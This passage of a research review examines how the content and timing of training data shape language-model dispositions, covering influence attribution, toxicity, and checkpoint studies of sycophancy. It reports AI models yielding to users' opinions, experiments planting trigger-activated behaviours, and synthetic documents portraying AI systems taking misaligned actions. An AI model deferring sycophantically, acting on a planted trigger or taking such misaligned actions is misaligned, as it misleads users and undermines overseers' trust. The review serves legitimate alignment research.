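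The evidence from language models is narrower. In the repeated-patterns experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model and multiplied the loss on tokens in those patterns by four for 500 steps at a time. In the earliest periods, this delayed induction or prevented it from forming properly. Around step 2,000 it made little difference, and after step 4,000 it brought induction forward, in the best case from about step 7,000 to step 5,000. All the runs started from the same initial weights, so other starting points might give different critical periods. Neither this experiment nor the measurements on the 14-million-parameter Pythia model involved a disposition.

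If a document's influence on a disposition also changes sign during training, then adding up its effects over the whole run could give a total near zero, even though the document mattered at two stages. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility for methods that combine estimates from many checkpoints. Their own method avoids the problem by estimating influence separately at each stage, but a peak at some checkpoint doesn't mean that the model was trained on the example then. The estimate is also defined for text the model hasn't been trained on yet, where it describes how the model would respond to a first exposure.

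### Tests on toxicity

Influence scores help trace a disposition only if they identify the text responsible for it. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that includes this task for toxicity and bias. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and confirmed that models trained on the mixture behaved unsafely more often. Each attribution method then had to rank the training examples by their relevance to a separate set of unsafe ones.

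In a harder version, the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which look like the unsafe examples but contain safe answers, and the attribution methods performed substantially worse. No method was consistently best across the benchmark, and in some applications simpler tools such as language-model classifiers matched or beat attribution.

The test is easier than tracing a diffuse disposition because the unsafe examples make up less than 1% of the data and the experimenters know which they are. A method also gets no credit for finding an apparently harmless conversation that made the model more toxic, although finding such text is the main reason to use attribution instead of a classifier.

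A 2025 experiment by Zachary Coalson and co-workers comes closer to the real problem because it involved no planted examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Coalson's team trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text and used influence functions to rank the documents by their contribution to toxic output. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by 21%.

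Either toxicity was spread over most of the corpus or the ranking was poor. Matlin and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which the document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson's team scored individual tokens instead and penalised about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. This suggests that toxicity may be diffuse across documents and still depend on a small share of their tokens. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because a penalty trains the model away from those tokens, which is more than removing text would do. The tokens are also still scattered through the corpus, so toxicity is no easier to date.

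### A planted behaviour with a known date

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on responses it writes itself, called rollouts, and a reward determines which ones it should produce more often. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution in this setting with a tool called BehaviorTrace, deliberately choosing a behaviour with a concentrated cause. He cites a 2026 study by Camila Blank and colleagues that found sycophancy spread so widely over a preference dataset that filtering it out meant removing much of the data.

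Nautiyal used ten example conversations to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, about half the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of randomly chosen rollouts had no effect.

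The attribution methods scored in the same range as a control that ranked training steps only by gradient size, without using the behaviour. When Nautiyal took as many top-ranked rollouts as had received the bonus, between 38% and 42% of them had actually received it, compared with about 9% by chance.

This result follows from the learning algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. A group whose answers all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the update. The planted bonus created differences in reward and therefore larger gradients. Among the early steps with non-zero gradients, every method performed at about chance level, partly because the methods gave all rollouts in a step the same score and so could hardly have done better.

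Nautiyal then generated new rollouts from a saved checkpoint and scored them individually. After correcting for fluency, he measured how often a method ranked a response with the trigger word above one without it from the same group. Chance is 0.5. The main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs with identical settings. A fresh sample from the second run's checkpoint scored 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. The gradient of the trigger word alone matched the behaviour in all three runs, so scoring tokens may work better than scoring whole responses here too.

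These results come from one small model, one learning algorithm and one artificial word that a text search could find, so they provide little evidence about how well attribution works in pretraining. The control still matters there, because gradient sizes also vary over a pretraining run. Wang and colleagues attributed the early peak in influence to large gradients, so a list of influential steps may mostly reflect when the model was changing quickly in general.

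### Using attribution to choose training data

Matlin and colleagues still think attribution should guide pretraining. They want researchers to use the rankings to find general properties of helpful or harmful text, then test those properties on new data, rather than select whatever ranks highest. Developers could reuse these properties to select data for other models, whereas a ranking applies only to the run that produced it.

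Their argument depends on the difference between what a document has contributed and what similar text would contribute next. They define the value of a change in the data relative to a particular checkpoint, data mix and remaining training budget. Text that helped form an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and other text may become useful only after the model has learned something else. A document's high past influence is therefore a poor reason to add more text like it.

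The paper reports no new experiments, and its main example is inconclusive because Coalson's team reused its token selections on the same web text. Matlin and colleagues accept that methods requiring less compute may be sufficient. They say their position would fail if selection rules derived from attribution did not beat classifiers and perplexity-based filters on new data with the same total compute, including the compute used to calculate influence scores.

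### Dating a disposition from a ranked list

If the order of the training data is public, a researcher could look up when each document on a list ranked by influence appeared in training, then count the documents in each training window. In a shuffled run, the counts should be roughly even whether the disposition formed suddenly or gradually, because shuffling sets each document's position in training and the influence function doesn't take that position into account. Some windows would still have high counts by chance. If 500 top sequences fell at random into 143 Pythia windows, the average would be 3.5 per window, but about four windows would contain eight or more.

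If developers had concentrated certain text in one stage, such as mid-training, an uneven count would show that influential material was more common there. But the model might already have acquired the disposition from earlier documents with low individual scores.

A ranked list is more useful for choosing what to study. For example, the results of the shutdown query suggest studying stories about survival as well as text about AI. Estimates from several checkpoints could then indicate when the model was most sensitive to such text.

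## Controlled training runs that vary the amount and timing of relevant text

Researchers can measure a text's influence directly, rather than estimate it, by training one model with the text and another without it. Each comparison takes at least two training runs, so they either use very small models or change a large amount of text at once.

### Adding a single passage

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. In 24 of the runs, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The replacement contained a 194-token passage about a real person whom the corpus mentions four times, a similar passage about an invented person, or a string of random characters. The other eight runs kept the original sequence. Runs with the same random seed had identical weights up to that step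 and used the same data afterwards, so any later difference between them came from that one sequence.

Because the rest of the sequence had changed too, Speck and Shepard isolated the passage's effect by comparing models that had trained on different passages. Fifty steps later, a model that had trained on a passage predicted it better than a model that had trained on the other one, by about 0.04 nats per token (nats are units of log-probability), which makes each token about 4% more probable on average. The difference had the same direction for all eight seeds, but they could no longer detect it by the end of training. For the invented person, the test would probably have detected an effect of 0.025, so the gain had at least shrunk. For the real person, the threshold was 0.079, which is too high to tell whether the gain had shrunk.

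Comparing the modified runs directly with the unmodified ones would have been misleading. By the end of training, one group of modified models differed from its unmodified counterparts by 0.052 nats per token on a passage it had never trained on, which is more than the effect that training on a passage had after fifty steps. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to a drift shared by all the modified runs. The weights also drifted, until the distance between a modified model and its counterpart reached 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights about as far as English prose did.

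The study did not measure a disposition, and it covered only one insertion date and one pair of readable passages. It was still an easier test than tracing a disposition, because it measured how well the model predicted the passage itself. A trait score is much less closely related to any one document, so similar drift could easily hide that document's effect.

Drift also appears when researchers insert more text into a larger model's training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that insertions into OLMo 2's training data shifted the loss on documents outside that data by an average of 0.024 nats per token. Two runs of the same recipe with different data orders differed by only 0.0001 on average. Hardware may explain some of the shift, but the rest would be the kind of interference that complicates difference-in-differences.

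### Removing or adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues changed whole categories of text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, at about $35,000 per model. One model used the unfiltered data. For another, they replaced the documents that their blocklist flagged with repeats of other documents, so the amount of training stayed the same.

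Two more models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents that other language models had written as news articles, research papers, film summaries and so on. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set, AI systems in high-stakes situations take the misaligned action, and in the other they take the aligned one.

Of the test questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and each of these had about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind that covered similar situations. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to other situations.

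The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the article-sourced questions and 40% on the textbook questions. The rates were 31% and 22% for the filtered model, 51% and 40% for the model with added misalignment documents, and 9% and 6% for the model with added alignment documents. Only the alignment documents therefore had an effect well beyond the situations they described.

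The gap between 45% and 31% is the most relevant result for diffuse dispositions, because the text that Tice and colleagues removed was natural and scattered through the corpus. Hostile portrayals of AI weren't necessarily responsible, since the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable text. The filtered model might also know less about how AI systems behave, but confusion about the questions can't explain a fall to 31%, because a model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned one half the time.

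The effect of synthetic text is a poor guide to the effect of natural text. Adding 1% synthetic alignment documents lowered the misalignment rate by 36 percentage points, while removing about 9% of the natural text lowered it by 14. The synthetic documents were much more focused and were written around the test scenarios. In a separate experiment with filtered data, Tice and colleagues used rewritten public-domain novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment far less than the targeted documents did. They suggest that most of a novel's tokens go to plot and scenery, and that the targeted documents may have worked better because they resembled the test. Two corpora with the same amount of text about well-behaved AI could therefore have very different effects.

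### Moving the text to a later stage

Tice and colleagues also added the synthetic documents only during mid-training, or only during an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows results after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, without a system prompt.

| Synthetic text | Synthetic tokens | Share of text while added | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
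|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | about 1% | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Aligned, mid-training only | 500 million | about 1% | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Aligned, final billion tokens | 500 million | 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | about 1% | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned, mid-training only | 500 million | about 1% | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 |
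| Misaligned, final billion tokens | 500 million | 50% | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |

In the base models, the final billion tokens had the largest effect in both directions, but this can't be attributed to timing alone because the density of synthetic text also changed. About half of the final billion tokens were synthetic (the rest repeated mid-training data), compared with about 1% in the other runs. The same 500 million synthetic tokens were spread over about 11,900 steps in mid-training but only about 240 here.

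Tice and colleagues also raised the learning rate, which had fallen to zero by the end of mid-training, back to its mid-training peak for the extra stage. If they had left it near zero, the extra text could hardly have changed the model. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of late timing, a high density of relevant text and the raised learning rate.

Comparing documents added throughout training with documents added only in mid-training avoids the problem of density. Both versions had the same share of synthetic text during mid-training, but the version with documents throughout also had 5 billion synthetic tokens earlier. These extra tokens seem to have weakened the effect. Misaligned documents raised the rate to 51% when present throughout and to 67% when present only in mid-training. Redundancy between documents can't explain this, because in the dilution example extra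 early documents may add almost nothing but never reduce the effect. An influence that changes sign during training could produce this result, and so could chance differences between runs.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition. Their error bars cover eight ways of wording the questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with another seed. Tice and colleagues cite work that found that training is fairly stable across seeds, but without repeated runs it is hard to know how much weight to give a difference of a few points.

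The model trained with misalignment documents throughout also changed unexpectedly, with its rate of misaligned choices falling substantially over the first 2,000 steps of mid-training. In that period it trained on about 8.4 billion tokens, of which roughly 84 million came from misalignment documents, the same share as before. Tice and colleagues found no obvious configuration error that would explain the fall.

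At the start of mid-training, the learning rate also went up and the sequences became eight times longer. The data included new sources and the multiple-choice questions that prepared the model for the test, so the earlier score may be less reliable. Someone with only the checkpoints and a count of misalignment documents might conclude that these documents had made the model more aligned.

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in Pythia by changing the text it saw late in training. They retrained the last 7% and, separately, the last 21% of its run, about 21 and 63 billion tokens, after changing most of the masculine pronouns to feminine ones. Both retrained models showed less bias than the original on a gender-bias benchmark. Each shared all its earlier training with the original, so the comparison isolates the effect of the altered text.

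Pronouns occur throughout ordinary text, so this experiment altered natural, scattered material without adding a new kind of document. It shows that changing pronouns late in training can affect a bias that earlier training has already shaped. It doesn't show that the late part of training matters more than the rest, because both changes continued to the end. Testing that would require making a similar change earlier in the run and then restoring the original pronouns.

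### Why more toxic text can lead to a less toxic model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the amount of toxic text while keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo model on a filtered web corpus mixed with posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained on each mixture twice, using different seeds.

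Toxicity was rated from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. The base model's toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text in its training data, up to 20%. However, several methods of reducing toxicity worked better on models trained with more 4chan text. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on 10% toxic data, using ToxiGen prompts.

| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
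|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The steered model has two opposing contributions:

final toxicity = base toxicity − reduction from steering

With 10% toxic data, base toxicity is 8 points higher than with clean data, but weak steering lowers it by about 33 points instead of 5, so the final score is 20 points lower. With supervised fine-tuning, the higher base toxicity and the larger reduction nearly cancel out, and the final score is less than 2 points lower than with clean data. Beyond 10% toxic data, toxicity under steering begins to rise again but stays below the level for clean data.

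Li and colleagues propose that a model with more examples of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly. A network has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i, with direction vᵢ of length 1, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

If the direction for toxicity overlaps strongly with the direction for something useful, steering against one also disturbs the other. In a tiny transformer with four-dimensional activations, Li and colleagues found that rare sequences became less entangled as they made those sequences more common.

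The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations of each attention head in the OLMo models. An attention head is a component that combines information from different tokens. With 25% toxic data, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average. More heads also had especially high accuracy, which matters because the steering method acts only on the 30 most accurate heads. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers did not measure entanglement in these models, and the results don't establish that better representations caused the improvement in steering.

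However, strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.23 in the model trained with 10% toxic data and to 2.88 in the model trained on clean data. Weak steering had little effect on the loss in either model. Li and colleagues used small models and an extreme source of toxic text, and they varied only its share of the data, so the results don't show whether its timing matters.

Still, the experiment shows why the number of toxic documents in the training data may not predict how toxic a finished assistant is. A researcher who compared these models only after preference optimisation would find less toxicity in the ones trained on more toxic text. Testing the base models too would show that this text had initially increased toxicity.

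Tice and colleagues found something similar in one case. After post-training, their model trained with misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. They suggest that the documents may have made the unwanted behaviour easier for post-training to target. But the two models that received such documents late chose it about 45% of the time. If their explanation is right, the effect may require early exposure or a larger amount of text, and these runs differed in both timing and amount.

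### Making controlled runs less expensive

Most researchers can't afford to train a new 6.9-billion-parameter model for every question. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) show in *Train Once, Answer All* that one training run can contain several experiments. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments that together changed 1.8% of the data. The existing OLMo 2 model served as the control for all ten. The experiments replicated earlier results, including those on benchmark contamination, memorisation and forgetting.

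None of the ten concerned a diffuse disposition. The closest trained the model to misbehave, for example by repeating the text it had received, when a prompt contained a particular trigger. That is a planted behaviour with a concentrated cause, like the nonsense word in Nautiyal's experiment.

Combining experiments in one training run works only if they don't affect one another's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such interactions with short continued-training runs before the main run and found them negligible. Interactions would be harder to rule out for dispositions, which affect responses to many kinds of prompts. For example, added toxic text might change how a model responds to disagreement and so alter the results of a sycophancy experiment in the same run.

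However, one of their techniques might help with timing. In an experiment on invented facts, the training program tested the model every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often those facts appeared, to keep the model's knowledge close to a target. An experimenter could try to control a trait score in the same way. If some stages required more text than others to keep the score on target, this would indicate that the model was less responsive to the text at those stages.

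Post-training adds to the expense, because researchers who care about the finished assistant have to repeat it after each change to the base model's data. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, avoid this with a method called grafting. They train the base model on synthetic documents, record the change in its weights, and add that change to a model that has already gone through post-training:

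θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ_documents

Here θ_post is the weights of the post-trained model and Δ_documents is the weight change learned by training the base model on the documents. The usual shortcut, training the post-trained model on the documents directly, had more side effects than grafting. For example, the unmodified Qwen3-14B model gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 3% chance of being real. This rose to 53% after direct training on documents about other things, compared with 18% after grafting. So the stage at which a model trains on documents can affect its unrelated beliefs as well as the intended behaviour.

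Grafting sometimes produced a weaker version of that behaviour, particularly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Nutter and colleagues also trained a model on the documents first and then instruction-tuned it. On several measures of coherence, the grafted model was closer to this model than the directly trained model was. But grafting reuses a post-training update learned without the documents, so it can't capture the kind of interaction that Li and colleagues found, where toxic text in pretraining changes how effective post-training is.

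### From added text to naturally mixed text

The experiments on groups of documents provide good evidence that the content of training data can change a disposition, and that a concentrated late addition can have a large effect. They don't show that the late part of an ordinary run is responsible for the disposition. Text added at the very end might have a large effect because the model is especially sensitive at that stage, or only because no further training follows to weaken the effect.

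To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could add the same documents at the same density early, midway or late in different runs. The learning rate would have to be the same whenever the documents were added, and the experimenter would score each model after the same amount of further training. This experiment would measure sensitivity to added text, but not how much the natural text contributes.

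To measure the effect of timing, an experimenter could remove text about AI from a different tenth of the training run each time. Tice and colleagues removed it from both pretraining and mid-training, so comparing their filtered and unfiltered models gives no information about timing. Testing each tenth with three different seeds would take 30 runs and, at about $35,000 per model, cost a little over a million dollars. Starting each run from a shared checkpoint just before the filtered section would save nearly half of that.

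Even this might show no effect in the finished models. In the dilution example with 10,000 relevant documents, removing any 1,000 of them lowers the final score by less than 0.0001. If natural text about AI is similarly redundant, the experimenter would need to score the models throughout training and look for a delay instead.

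## Checkpoint records of sycophancy and toxicity

Published checkpoints let researchers score a model throughout an ordinary training run without paying for a new one. Nobody varied the data in these runs experimentally, so the scores can show when a disposition changed but not what changed it. The most detailed record is of sycophancy, which Huang and Cai tested in 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages. A lineage is the training path that leads to one released model, so two assistants built on the same base model count as two lineages.

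### The planted-verdict test

Huang and Cai give the model a short moral story with a planted first verdict, then have it give a second verdict. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Capitulation is how much more likely the model is to reverse the planted verdict when the user disagrees than after a neutral remark. Each checkpoint is tested on every story with both possible planted verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", so all checkpoints start from the same answers and a reversal counts whether or not the planted verdict was correct.

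A second score, deference, measures how far the second verdict follows the user's stated opinion, averaged over the two planted verdicts:

deference = ½ · [P("wrong" if the user says wrong) − P("wrong" if the user says acceptable)]

The deference score also uses opinions that support the planted verdict, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the model always repeats the user's view. A separate capitulation score covers bare challenges such as "Are you sure?", because they name no verdict for the model to adopt.

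### Three training histories

In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction data. Deference rose from 0.21 to 0.43 over the same steps. Capitulation to bare challenges rose later, from −0.03 at step 2,000 to 0.17 at step 4,000.

Part of the increase in capitulation came from the model reversing its verdicts less often when nobody disagreed with it. Huang and Cai's figures imply that reversals after an opposing opinion rose from about 70% to 91%, while reversals after the neutral remark fell from 46% to about 32%. That fall accounts for roughly two fifths of the increase. It also raised the highest possible capitulation score, which was 0.54 when 46% of verdicts reversed after the neutral remark.

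K2-Horizon 3.7B, by contrast, already deferred and capitulated at the first checkpoint that Huang and Cai measured, and its scores showed no sustained trend over 53 checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training. The behaviour must have formed before the first checkpoint, but the records don't show how long before.

In the Apertus v1 8B pretraining checkpoints that passed the comprehension check, capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26. It was 0.10 in the base model, 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.30 in the released model. Apertus's pretraining data included some instruction-style text, so the presence of such text alone can't explain the jump in OLMo-3, although its amount or format might.

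Post-training raised capitulation in some cases and lowered it in others. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change between base and released model was 0.11. On the moral stories, OLMo-3 7B's Think version capitulated more than the base model and its Instruct version less. The direction of the change also depends on the questions, since the Instruct version capitulated more than the base model on a second set about factual claims (0.50 compared with 0.39).

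### Which questions make a model yield

Huang and Cai distinguish how much a model yields to pressure on average from its item map, which records how far pressure moves it on each of the 240 questions. Two models can have similar averages but yield on different questions. For example, Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the Llama-3.1 8B base, but on the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 and only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

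To compare two checkpoints, Huang and Cai use one to predict the item map of the other. Some verdicts reverse easily even without pressure, and this alone could make two maps look similar. The prediction therefore starts with a profile of 16 measurements per question, which describe how the first checkpoint answers when nobody disagrees with it. They then calculate how much the first checkpoint's own map improves the prediction:

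agreement = 1 − error(profile + map) / error(profile)

The errors are sums of squared prediction errors on questions not used to fit the predictor. An agreement of 0 means the map adds nothing to the profile, and 1 means it makes the prediction perfect.

Median agreement between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints was only 0.01 to 0.13 for the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models. K2-Horizon was an exception, with medians of 0.60 and 0.43 for its two sizes during mid-training. Agreement within the post-training of OLMo and Tülu-3 models was between 0.65 and 0.99.

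Measurement noise may explain some of the low values, but probably not all of them. Late in OLMo-3 7B's mid-training, the map at step 40,000 predicted the map at step 45,000 with an agreement of 0.68, and the step 45,000 map predicted the one at the end of the stage with an agreement of 0.90, so the method can detect a stable pattern. But the map at the end of mid-training predicted the first map of the next stage with an agreement of just 0.09. Average capitulation was still 0.54 in the finished base model, so the average shows little of this change.

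The jump in OLMo-3 shows when average yielding rose, but the finished assistant's tendency to yield on a particular question may have formed much later. Across the 29 lineages, the median agreement between the base model's map and the released model's was 0.03. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting the final pattern from the checkpoint after preference optimisation removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting it from another assistant trained from the same base removed 19%. For five OLMo-3 models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, the base model predicted more of the final pattern, between 33% and 94%.

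Unstable item maps also make small test sets risky. A researcher who tracked ten questions through pretraining could find jumps that disappear in an average over 240. However, the low agreement concerns only the differences left after accounting for the profile. In the released models, the profile alone explained a median of 71% of the variation in how strongly one of the opposing opinions affected different moral questions, so neighbouring checkpoints may still have a lot in common.

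### Three benchmarks across the training stages

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked whether preference optimisation is the main cause of sycophancy, as many researchers assume. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 after each main training stage. Huang and Cai also tested all three families, so the two studies differ mainly in their measures.

Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks, all scored as percentages. SycEval measures how often the model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question for an incorrect one when challenged with invented evidence. In the Perez test, users describe their background and views, and the score is how often the model sides with them on a disputed question, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether the model, when asked for personal advice, validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful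 premise.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo-3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu-3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo-3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu-3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
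| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo-3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu-3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimisation raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Every model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference optimisation. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly develops during pretraining and SFT.

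The 92% figure sometimes understates the later stages' contribution, because it includes whatever the base model already showed. In Tülu-3, the Perez score rose by 21.4 points between the base and released models. SFT contributed 12.7 points and preference optimisation 7.2, about a third of the rise. In OLMo-3, the largest increase on the same test, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

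Comparing only the main stages can also hide changes between them. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after mid-training, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. Comparing only the base and SFT scores would show a modest decline.

### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found an activation direction in each released model by comparing its activations on answers that agreed with the user with those on answers that didn't. They then ran samples of training text through the model and scored each example by subtracting μ from its activation and projecting the result onto this direction. Here μ is the mean activation over all the training text they sampled for that model family, so a score of zero is average for the family.

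| Model | Pretraining | Mid-training | SFT | Preference data | SFT examples per preference example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.069 | +0.020 | +0.025 | +0.025 | about 43 |
| OLMo-3 7B | −0.077 | −0.021 | +0.052 | +0.066 | about 17 |
| Tülu-3 8B | −0.034 | not scored | +0.014 | +0.001 | about 7 |

Tülu-3's pretraining figure comes from a substitute corpus because Meta has not published the data for the Llama base model. SFT and preference data had the same average sycophancy score in SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher in OLMo-3 and lower in Tülu-3, but all three models trained on far more SFT examples than preference examples. In every model family, the four datasets with the highest averages were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT probably gave the models most of their exposure to sycophantic text.

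They caution that a high projection only suggests that a dataset strengthened sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets often contained personas, named individuals and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly measure a warm tone. Steering the models along this direction raised a judge's sycophancy ratings of open-ended answers by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu-3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo-3, well within the margin of error. Steering OLMo-3 in the opposite direction lowered its ratings by 11 points.

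The low scores for pretraining text are hard to interpret because some of the difference between pretraining and SFT data could come from the chat format. Yang and colleagues say that subtracting μ removes the constant difference between chat-formatted and plain text, but they subtract the same μ from every example in a family, which leaves the gap between any two examples unchanged.

Counting examples also treats the two stages as if they trained the model in the same way. SFT trains it to reproduce each response, while preference optimisation trains it to favour one response over another, so the difference between the paired responses matters more than their average. In all three families, the preferred responses had higher projections onto the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. This suggests that the preference data favoured that direction, even where the average projection was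 no higher than for SFT.

Dating the change to SFT also doesn't identify its original source. Other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already gone through preference optimisation. Human preferences could have influenced the new model through this text before its own preference stage began.

### Why studies disagree about base models

Both studies find substantial sycophancy before preference optimisation and find that later stages can raise or lower it. They differ on how sycophantic base models are, and Yang and colleagues' benchmarks also differ from one another. In all three model families, SFT lowered the SycEval score but raised the Perez and ELEPHANT scores.

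The measured sycophancy of the Llama-3.1 8B base model depends heavily on the test. Its SycEval score in Yang and colleagues' study was 59%, but its capitulation on Huang and Cai's factual claims was only 0.06. Yao and colleagues divided multiple-choice questions into five groups by how firmly the model held its answer. The model gave up at most about a fifth of its correct answers in any group when the user replied that the answer seemed wrong, but it switched on about half when the user named a different answer.

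Several features of SycEval could raise the scores of base models. The user offers a specific wrong answer, in some versions with an invented citation. For base models without a chat format, the prompt then ends with "Revised Answer:", which suggests that a different answer should follow. The benchmark also has no neutral remark for comparison, so it may count reversals that would have happened even if the user hadn't disagreed.

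Yao and colleagues propose that two behaviours have different origins. The first is giving weight to a claim placed before the question. All four base models in their main experiments did this, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The second is giving up an answer after a bare challenge, which was much more common after post-training. They could measure the second in only three base models, all from other families, because the OLMo-2 base stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. In Huang and Cai's OLMo-3 results, capitulation to bare challenges rose during mid-training, which suggests that it can begin before post-training.

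The label "base" can also obscure when a change happened. OLMo-3's base model has already gone through mid-training, so the jump that Huang and Cai found happened before the first column of the benchmark table. A study that starts with the finished base model would count the jump as part of pretraining.

### The record for toxicity

The record for toxicity is older and less direct. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, tested all 360 checkpoints of Amber on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. At every checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier on each of the model's 32 layers to distinguish toxic from harmless statements using the activation at the last token. Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

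These results show when the model became able to distinguish toxic text, not when it developed a tendency to produce it. A model could have a clear internal representation of toxicity and rarely write anything toxic. Li and colleagues' experiment with forum posts also showed that clearer representations may make toxicity easier to reduce. Qian and colleagues reported a compatible result. They steered AmberChat, a chat model fine-tuned from Amber, with an activation direction from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. This roughly halved the share of toxic outputs with little effect on perplexity.

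Since each classifier was trained separately, high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the distinction when it generates text. To find out when toxic behaviour emerged, researchers would have to sample continuations from each checkpoint and rate them. No newer study seems to have done this for a large open model with its original training data.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studies a related trait, social bias, on a much smaller scale. It tracks bias as small models train on a corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences are toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences reduced bias significantly and slightly worsened performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences worsened performance by a similar amount but didn't reduce bias as much, so the reduction didn't come simply from having less text. Rewriting the toxic sentences with another language model reduced bias surprisingly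 little, possibly because the rewritten text contained that model's own biases. The deletions applied to the whole corpus, so they are evidence about the effect of toxic text but not about when in training it mattered. The experiments also don't measure how much toxic text the models produce.

### What a jump at a stage boundary can identify

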